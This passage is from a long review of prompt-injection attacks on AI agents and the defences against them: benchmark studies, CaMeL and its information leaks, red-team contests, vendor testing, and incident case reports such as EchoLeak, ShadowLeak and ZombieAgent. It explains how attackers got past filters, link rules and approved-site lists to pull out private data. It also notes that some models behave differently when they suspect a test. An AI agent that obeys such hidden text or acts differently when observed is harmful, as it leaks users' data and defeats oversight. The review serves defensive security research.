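Still, other researchers using different tests have found that defences do worse against stronger attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), every type of defence tested did worse against adaptive attacks than static ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), defending models resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model became more capable. One of its experiments used 80 AgentDojo cases, as Nasr and colleagues had. An existing attack method succeeded in two cases, and an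 adaptive attacker with only 25 queries succeeded in six.

### What the percentages leave out

Companies usually combine several defences, but these studies mostly tested them one at a time. Nasr and colleagues also tested filters in front of MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B with extra training. With the PIGuard filter, the search succeeded in 61% of cases on ordinary Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign, so the extra training gave no visible benefit on top of the filter. Both defences are probabilistic, though, and none of these studies tested a filter together with restricted permissions, user approval and a security team that closes suspicious accounts.

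The researchers also had advantages that many criminals lack. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a filter, for example, their search could use the filter's score for how likely each attempt was to be hostile. A real attacker would often learn only that an attempt had failed. The researchers had ample computing power too, so their results don't show what resources an attack on a live product would require.

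The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues generally followed the test procedure from each defence's original paper, so RPO's 98% is for jailbreaks, while PIGuard's 71% is for prompt injections against an agent. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much each defence interfered with normal work, so a defence that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

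Benchmarks also go out of date. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on existing cases, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 20% succeeded with MELON. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests few cases, so the difference between the two figures probably means little. If a vendor reports no successful attacks on an old benchmark, the reason may be only that its model is newer than the attacks.

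### An earlier round with images

Researchers had been through the same cycle with image recognition. An attacker can make a model misidentify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, the signal an attacker uses to work out which pixel changes will help. Attacks that worked around the missing gradient showed that the models still made the same mistakes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attack has to be tailored to each defence by hand. According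 to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the defences that have survived such tests all have serious drawbacks, such as lower accuracy on ordinary images or the need for much more computation.

Nasr and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier studies, think language-model defences were tested less well in 2025 than image defences had been a decade before. They blame the tools available. For images, a standard program that needed little computing power could find attacks better than any person could, so researchers could test a defence thoroughly by adapting the program to it. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and automated attacks on language models were slow, needed a lot of computing power and often did worse than a skilled person. Many researchers went back to lists of known attacks or ran a general-purpose program with a small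 computing budget. Success is also harder to define. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the field is making no progress, points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to protect.

### Designs that limit what hostile text can do

Some defences work because they don't depend on the model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, keeping a known secret out of an answer is a fairly simple job for code, and an agent that sends emails and makes payments needs broader protection.

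CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses an agent's actions before the agent reads anything hostile. Nasr and colleagues didn't attack it, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail against this design. Five members of Nasr's team had also helped to create CaMeL, so tests by other people are especially useful.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting minutes to a client whose address is in a shared file. CaMeL gives a planning model the request and a description of the available tools, but not the file. The planning model writes a short program that opens the file, finds the address and sends the minutes there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns the address. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

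Hostile text in the file can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. It could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore needs more than two separate models. The interpreter also checks a set of security policies before it uses any tool. One policy might forbid sending private minutes to anyone who lacks permission to read them.

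In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the guarantee as two requirements. The agent's actions must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and every tool call must obey the policies. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add one.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't make the text the agent reads trustworthy. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, the agent may pay a forged one. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from its threat model.

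### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with little reduction in the number of tasks completed. Later tests found a much larger reduction. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its security policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model, because the policies also blocked legitimate tasks.

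No attack succeeded in the nearly 600 attacked runs that finished with the policies on, compared with five in just over 600 with them off. The fixed plan therefore provided most of the protection. The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They may matter more against an adaptive attacker than against the benchmark's fixed attacks, because an adaptive attacker could concentrate on changing an address or an amount, which the plan alone doesn't prevent.

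Even without policies, planning in advance reduces the share of tasks that agents complete. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, that share fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Agents often discover halfway through a task that they need an extra step, and CaMeL can take that step only if the planning model anticipated it. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

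A company might reasonably prefer a weaker defence that completes more tasks. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL held the attack success rate to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. But PromptArmor offers no guarantee, and its attack success rate could rise a lot once attackers adapt to it.

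*Learning to Inject* (2026), which presents an automated attack, similarly argues that designs like CaMeL remove the opening the attack needs but give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Attacks on CaMeL and its successors

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system of several agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, one agent read a database containing hostile text, a second summarised the results, and a third emailed the summary to a colleague. The first two agents treated the text as untrusted. But the second included the summary in its instructions to the third, which trusted those instructions as if they came from a user. The third agent then emailed the private data to the attacker as well as to the colleague.

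The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, has agents pass instructions and untrusted data to one another separately. On a version of AgentDojo with teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by a further 3.2 points on average. The 12.9% is an average across models with very different rates, including 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only mean the benchmark's attacks were weak.

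Garby and colleagues found two leaks in the way CaMeL tracks information. First, a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value shows that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark that value as secret. Second, CaMeL retries after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one small fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

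Garby and colleagues built a replacement with a computer-checked mathematical proof that information can't escape in these ways. It completed between 31 and 36 of the 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user told the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent can do such tasks only because its plan can mark certain data as trusted in advance. Without that permission, it blocked every attack but completed fewer tasks. They have so far tested the system only on banking.

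CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a much longer program with branches for everything it expected to see. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It was still vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering, in which a misleading image sends the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a hostile site. Policies help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

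Most of the good results for CaMeL and its successors come from tests with fixed attacks, which also made earlier defences look secure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves open whether such designs would withstand a strong adaptive attacker, and proposes a test. The attacker would know the policies and try to forge the labels that record where data came from, infer secrets from which actions are blocked, and persuade the user to approve something harmful.

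## Public contests and vendors' tests of their own products

Most laboratory studies test one defence at a time against a few attackers with a limited budget. In public contests, hundreds of people compete for money, and a vendor can repeat the same attack on each new release. Both come closer to real use than laboratory studies do, although contestants attacked simulated products and vendors designed their own tests.

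### Three contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a website where people compete to attack AI models whose names it hides. In spring 2025 it offered $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents break the rules set for them, for example by showing a patient someone else's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants could attack through the chat, as a user would, or through material the agent read.

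*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's contest, which simulated an email assistant. Each participant wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a particular message to an outside address. Participants knew which defences they faced and weren't penalised for failure, but they couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025 and limited to prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

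| | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Microsoft, December 2024 to April 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Targets | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 2 models in an email assistant, with added defences | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | about 3,000 of the 370,724 attempts in the first phase | 8,648 |

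About 3% of attempts succeeded in each Gray Swan contest, and under 1% in the first phase of Microsoft's. These rates are a poor measure of how secure the models were, because they include beginners' failures and people's early drafts. In the spring contest, attackers eventually got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat.

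Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the late 2025 contest. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against it, and at least once in every scenario. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that people were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing the hostile text. The contest allowed only one turn, so participants could not adjust an attack in the middle of a task.

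In the first phase of Microsoft's contest, the assistant did exactly what the attacker wanted about 24,400 times, but detectors around the model flagged all but about 3,000 of those emails. Microsoft's own production filter was the weakest detector. In later tests on the emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool, two versions of the filter caught 60% and 68%, while a language model asked to judge each email caught 99.4%. Teams that got past the filter needed 89 attempts on average, compared with 506 for the judge. However, the judge costs much more to run.

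Combining the defences helped further. In a task that required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind Microsoft's filter alone eventually succeeded, compared with 17% against all the defences together.

### Attacks that work on other models

Jain and colleagues found that only 12% of their successful attacks also worked on a different model. The contests suggest that the best attacks work on other models much more often. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

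Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the spring and also found that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. In the late 2025 contest, one template with minor changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant contributed all 63 versions. Attacks may transfer less well than the contest results suggest, because participants who had beaten one model could adapt the attack for others before anyone measured transfer.

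Microsoft's contest attacks also worked on models that nobody had attacked during the contest. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them without the detectors, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time on MetaSecAlign, the model with extra training against injections, although the success rate in earlier benchmarks had been below 5%. These were fixed attacks too, but people had written them to get past real defences, and many read like normal office email.

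### Whether larger models resist better

Larger models aren't reliably better at resisting attacks. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models the link could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

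Within one company's range, the larger model may resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, in order of increasing capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are. Google's researchers noticed that greater capability can also make a model less secure, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's.

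### What contests change

Microsoft used the first phase of its contest to strengthen the defences for the second, which began 38 days later. It blocked the earlier attacks and paraphrases of them, updated its filter, rewrote the judge's instructions and removed special characters from incoming emails. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were on.

Because Microsoft made these changes together, the result doesn't show which of them worked. The attackers had also improved. The original version of Microsoft's filter caught 60% of the effective attacks from the first phase but only 43% of those from the second. This is fairly direct evidence that each side drove the other to improve, and in this case the defenders gained more.

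Gray Swan's contests affect products less directly. The organisers give each participating company the attacks on its own models, and give the British and American government institutes the full set. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan held six rounds of the injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round so that vendors couldn't just prepare for the old ones.

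### From an automated attack to a fix

Manual testing is too slow to cover every new version of a model, so vendors also build software that attacks their own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. The researchers generated thousands of fictional conversations in which a user had revealed something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event in which an attack program had placed hostile text.

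The program tested each version of the text on a batch of conversations, measured how close Gemini came to leaking the private data, and revised the text. It used many conversations because a real attacker doesn't know what the victim has said to the assistant, so the text has to work in almost any conversation. Producing a highly effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

To turn these attacks into training data, Google first had a language model write thousands more, using the successful ones as examples. To get a correct response to each, the researchers added a warning to Gemini's prompt and used a separate check to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining responses, which completed the user's request and ignored the hostile text. This training did not noticeably reduce the model's general performance.

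OpenAI tests the agent in its Atlas browser with an automated attacker, a language model that learns from its successes and failures. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can try a draft in a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over criminals. The attacker can get the agent to carry out harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Besides retraining the agent, OpenAI uses the records to improve its monitors and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

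Vendors can use attacks to improve filters as well as models. In its November 2025 account of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic describes filters that scan all the untrusted content the agent sees, including images and deceptive buttons. Anthropic says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Both could be true, since OpenAI's attacker can use information that a human tester may lack.

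None of these companies has published how long it takes to go from finding an attack to releasing a fix. OpenAI announced its security update for Atlas on 22 December 2025, two months after Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that people had posted successful attacks on the browser. Those two months don't measure OpenAI's speed, because the update was prompted by attacks that OpenAI's own attacker had found, and OpenAI did not say when it found them. Anthropic announced improved safeguards about three months after the first preview of its extension. That interval and the 38 days between Microsoft's phases suggest that a substantial round of improvements takes weeks or months, though a vendor can block a particular attack sooner.

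### Success rates from release to release

Vendors publish many of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Gemini figures below come from Shi and colleagues. The August figures for Claude's browser extension come from Anthropic's launch announcement, except the number of cases, which comes from *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The November figures come from Anthropic's later account. The 2026 figures come from three summaries of Anthropic's system cards: *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

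| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards around the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, email, 2025 | Adaptive search | 2,700 queries for 2.0; 2,160 for 2.5 | None | 2.0: 99.8% of conversations; 2.5: 53.6% |
| Gemini, calendar, 2025 | Adaptive search | 4,320 queries for 2.0; 2,160 for 2.5 | None | 2.0: 100% of conversations; 2.5: 94.6% |
| Gemini, old attacks, 2025 | Attacks developed against 2.0 | 1,799 prompts | None | 2.0: 92% of prompts; 2.5: 18% |
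| Claude browser extension, August 2025 | Anthropic's prepared attacks | 123 test cases | None, then the first set | 23.6%, then 11.2% |
| Claude browser extension, November 2025 | Program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | None | Sonnet 4.5: 13.8% of attempts; Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| The same | The same | The same | Improved set | Sonnet 4.5: 1.9% of attempts; Opus 4.5: 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, April 2026 | Attacks from the spring 2025 contest | 1 | Unspecified | Opus 4.6: about 18%; Mythos Preview: 0.1% |
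| Claude coding agent, June 2026 | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | Unspecified | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Fable 5: 0.41% |
| Gray Swan injection test, July 2026 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | Unspecified | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Opus 5: 2.0% |

Each row compares models or safeguards under one test, and nearly all show a clear improvement. Figures from different rows don't form a trend. For example, Claude's browser figures of 11.2% in August and 1.4% in November come from tests with different attackers.

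Google's training made most old attacks on Gemini fail, but a search adapted to the new model still found text that worked in 94.6% of calendar conversations. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had tested only the old attacks. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell by an average of 47 percentage points across three kinds of attack and both tasks. It fell most for attacks that add strings of random characters, while attacks in ordinary language remained much more effective.

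Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. In Anthropic's November test, replacing the old safeguards on Sonnet 4 reduced the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, while switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%. Similarly, in Google's calendar test, adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it could also stop users from sharing their own data.

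The success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A company that published only the first figure would have made the model look far safer. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%, so the model evidently resisted some attacks or scenarios much more consistently than others.

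New releases can also resist attacks less well than older models. Mythos 5 ranked between two older models on coding and computer-use tests in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, although it had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had adjusted their refusals to compensate.

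### Whether lower rates will last

The vendor chooses the attacker in most of these tests. Anthropic's browser attacker combined techniques already known to work, so the results don't show how the product would handle a new technique. Vendors also choose what to publish. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for Opus 4.6 at different numbers of attempts and with safeguards on and off, while two competitors published neither comparison. OpenAI gave no attack success rate for Atlas before or after its December update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

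Outside testing reduces this problem. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first, but 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. By June 2026, Anthropic's system cards included a live bug bounty as well as automated tests. Gray Swan's latest contest, a three-week bounty sponsored by Reflection and other developers, goes further by targeting the software that companies use to run their agents.

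Tests also become easier as vendors learn what is in them. In 2025 Zou and colleagues found that ten attempts were enough to make most models fail in nearly every scenario of their benchmark. A year later, Mythos Preview's failure rate on the same benchmark was close to zero even after 100 attempts. This may be real progress, but developers had also had a year to train against similar attacks.

The newest models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises an artificial inbox might be more careful with it than with a real one.

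Even a very low attack success rate can matter when millions of people use a product. Anthropic described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 then reached 0% across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because real attackers will look for attacks the test left out.

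Google and OpenAI reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack to be useful. If attacks take more time, money and skill, some criminals will give up and others will have to use methods that are easier to detect. Microsoft's contest supports this argument. Successful teams needed nearly six times as many attempts against the language-model judge as against the filter, which would give a vendor watching for repeated failures many more chances to notice an attacker.

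Google's own measurements are less clear. The best text found by the adaptive search worked less often against Gemini 2.5 than against 2.0, especially in the email test, but the search needed fewer queries to find it in both the email and calendar tests.

Making attacks harder also protects less when attackers can share what they find. One person may spend weeks beating the strongest model, and others can then use the same text on weaker ones with almost no effort. AI is also making new attacks easier to write. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 attacks based on the techniques in Microsoft's contest, without letting it learn from failures. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. The vendor's gain therefore lasts only while its defences improve faster than attackers' tools and shared techniques.

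## Case reports of attacks on live products

Contests and vendors' own tests mostly use invented inboxes and fictional users. Researchers also attack the products that customers use, and many publish a dated account of what they found, when they told the vendor and what the vendor did. Several accounts of the same product can show whether a demonstration led to a change and how long that change remained effective.

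Under coordinated disclosure, it is usually the private report that prompts the repair, perhaps helped by the knowledge that publication is coming.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it something, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant material, which it passes to a language model. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, worked out how a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak that material. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the victim never opened the email or clicked on anything. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711, with a CVSS severity score of 9.3.

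Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim's researchers got past four protections:

- A filter was supposed to catch prompt injections. They worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the filter let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link.
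- The page that displays Copilot's answers could load images only from approved sites. One of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses on request, including an attacker's.
- Copilot normally names its sources. The email told it not to, and it obeyed.

The link removal and the list of approved sites failed because of bugs in ordinary software, which Microsoft could fix. The other two failures are harder to fix because a request to a colleague and an instruction to an AI can use the same words.

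The repair took five months, a long time for a hosted product. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, called that very much on the high side in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more problems in May. Gruss thought part of the delay came from finding the right teams inside Microsoft and explaining a kind of flaw that was new to them. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak*, and customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's account came out on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

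*EchoLeak* describes the flaw as the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a live AI product. Aim's own claim is narrower. Ravia acknowledges that earlier attacks also leaked data, but says they required the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or were tightly limited in what data they could extract.

### What Microsoft changed more widely

Two changes to Copilot go beyond the Teams service. *EchoLeak* reports that Copilot began removing embedded images and the less common kind of link from material from outside the company. Microsoft also reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. The second change protects against more attacks, but makes Copilot less useful to anyone who works with people outside the company.

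Microsoft told Goldman that it was adding more layers of defence but didn't say which. A month later it published a general account of how it defends against injections. In it, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to limit the harm they do, much as operating systems limit the harm from memory errors that programmers have failed to remove. For example, a company can label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them, and Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

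EchoLeak cannot confidently be credited with any of this. The account never mentions it, and credits Johann Rehberger's earlier report for the decision to block leaks through images. If Microsoft had already blocked these leaks by January 2025, EchoLeak bypassed that defence.

The repair did not end this kind of attack on Copilot. In 2026 the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack that could extract emails, security codes and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a link. Varonis's account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a chain of three weaknesses. One was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the vendor's server to fetch an address. The Teams service in EchoLeak had the same type of weakness, although SearchLeak may have used a different service. Microsoft rated the new flaw critical and fixed it.

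*EchoLeak* also estimates that strict limits on where the page could send requests would have stopped the leak, while marking outside text as untrusted would not have been enough. This is an informed opinion based entirely on published material, without experiments. The later cases are mostly consistent with it, because the attacks keep succeeding at the point where data leaves.

### ChatGPT and the rule about links

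Deep Research is an agent in ChatGPT that can search the web and, if the user allows it, the user's mailbox. In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email with nearly invisible text could make the agent collect private data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft left no trace on the victim's computer or in the employer's systems. Radware reported the flaw, which it called ShadowLeak, to OpenAI on 18 June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware published its findings in September.

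ShadowLeak made the agent add stolen data to the end of a web address and then open it. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them, even if explicitly told to add something. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* confirms that this blocked ShadowLeak.

Radware reported ZombieAgent, a way around the rule, in the same month that it published ShadowLeak. The attacker supplied a set of finished addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and the agent spelled out the data by opening them in the right order. This didn't break the rule, which controlled only what each address contained and not which addresses the agent chose to open. Microsoft had warned of this kind of leak in its July account, noting that an agent can reveal a single fact just by using or not using a tool. Garby and colleagues found a similar leak in CaMeL.

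ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they would persist into later conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December, about three months after the report, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Under the new, broader rule, the agent could open links from emails only if the links appeared in a well-known public index, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. An attacker's private list of addresses would fail that test, whatever order the agent opened them in.

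This is the clearest example of attack and defence driving each other. Radware attacked the same product twice, and each time OpenAI changed the behaviour the attack had relied on. The case also shows how quickly a narrow fix can be bypassed. OpenAI's first rule had been in place for no more than about two months when Radware reported the bypass, and *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes the effort needed as modest.

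### Salesforce and the form on the website

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that use those records. Many of these companies have a website form where potential customers can leave a name and a message. Anyone can fill in the form, and an agent may later read what they wrote.

Noma Security hid instructions in a form field and got a Salesforce agent to send customer data out inside a request for an image. Salesforce's page loaded images only from approved sites, but the registration of one approved address had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about $5. They reported the flaw, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce had changed the product by 8 September, and Noma published on 25 September, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven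 Data Leak Risk*. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed prompt injection closely, writes that Salesforce corrected its list of approved sites and then stopped its agents from producing links to any address not on a trusted list.

The second change went further than the reported flaw required, but it covered only links. In April 2026 a start-up called Capsule Security published PipeLeak, an attack that also began with hostile text in a public form. The agent sent the records by email, which it was allowed to use. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and that the employee who had set the agent to work saw no sign of a leak.

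Salesforce had recommended that customers have a person approve the agent's actions. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, objected that an agent that needs approval for every step isn't really an agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said after VentureBeat's article appeared that it had fixed the specific scenario and that agents would now ask for confirmation by default before actions involving email. This is less than the step-by-step approval Paz objected to, since the agent can still read and update records without asking. But it protects customers only if employees read each request before approving it, and people who see dozens a day may stop reading them.

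### Copilot Studio and a bypass that may not have happened

Companies can build their own agents on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform. In February 2025 the security company Zenity found that an outsider could hijack a customer service agent built on the platform and extract data from it. The timeline in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* starts on 21 February. Sharbat (2025) reports in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* that Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months, apparently by blocking the particular text Zenity had used.

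Capsule attacked the same platform on 24 November 2025. A hostile comment in a form made an agent look up customer data and email it to an outside address. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, called ShareLeak, on 5 December and fixed it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule found it. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-21520 and a CVSS score of 7.5. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official catalogue entry, became public on 22 January. Capsule published its detailed account on 15 April.

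Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Microsoft's patch had failed to stop the leak. VentureBeat's headline is easy to misread that way, but the article doesn't describe any test after the patch. During Capsule's testing, one of Microsoft's safety systems flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still leaked because a separate data-loss prevention system treated the email as an authorised action. ShareLeak is therefore good evidence that flagging an attack doesn't stop it if nothing acts on the warning, and that Copilot Studio remained open to injections after Zenity's report, but it isn't evidence of a patch bypass.

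Microsoft's Copilot for individual consumers has a similar history. On 31 August 2025, Varonis reported a flaw called Reprompt, which made Copilot run hidden instructions after one click on a crafted link. Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal*. In August 2026, Microsoft fixed another flaw found by Varonis, in which a crafted link again ran instructions automatically, this time in both the consumer and office versions. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that the researchers learned of the flaw from Copilot's own answers to their questions. That entry is an AI-generated summary, and it does not specify whether the new attack got past the January fix or used a route the fix did not cover.

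### Reports that vendors first turned away

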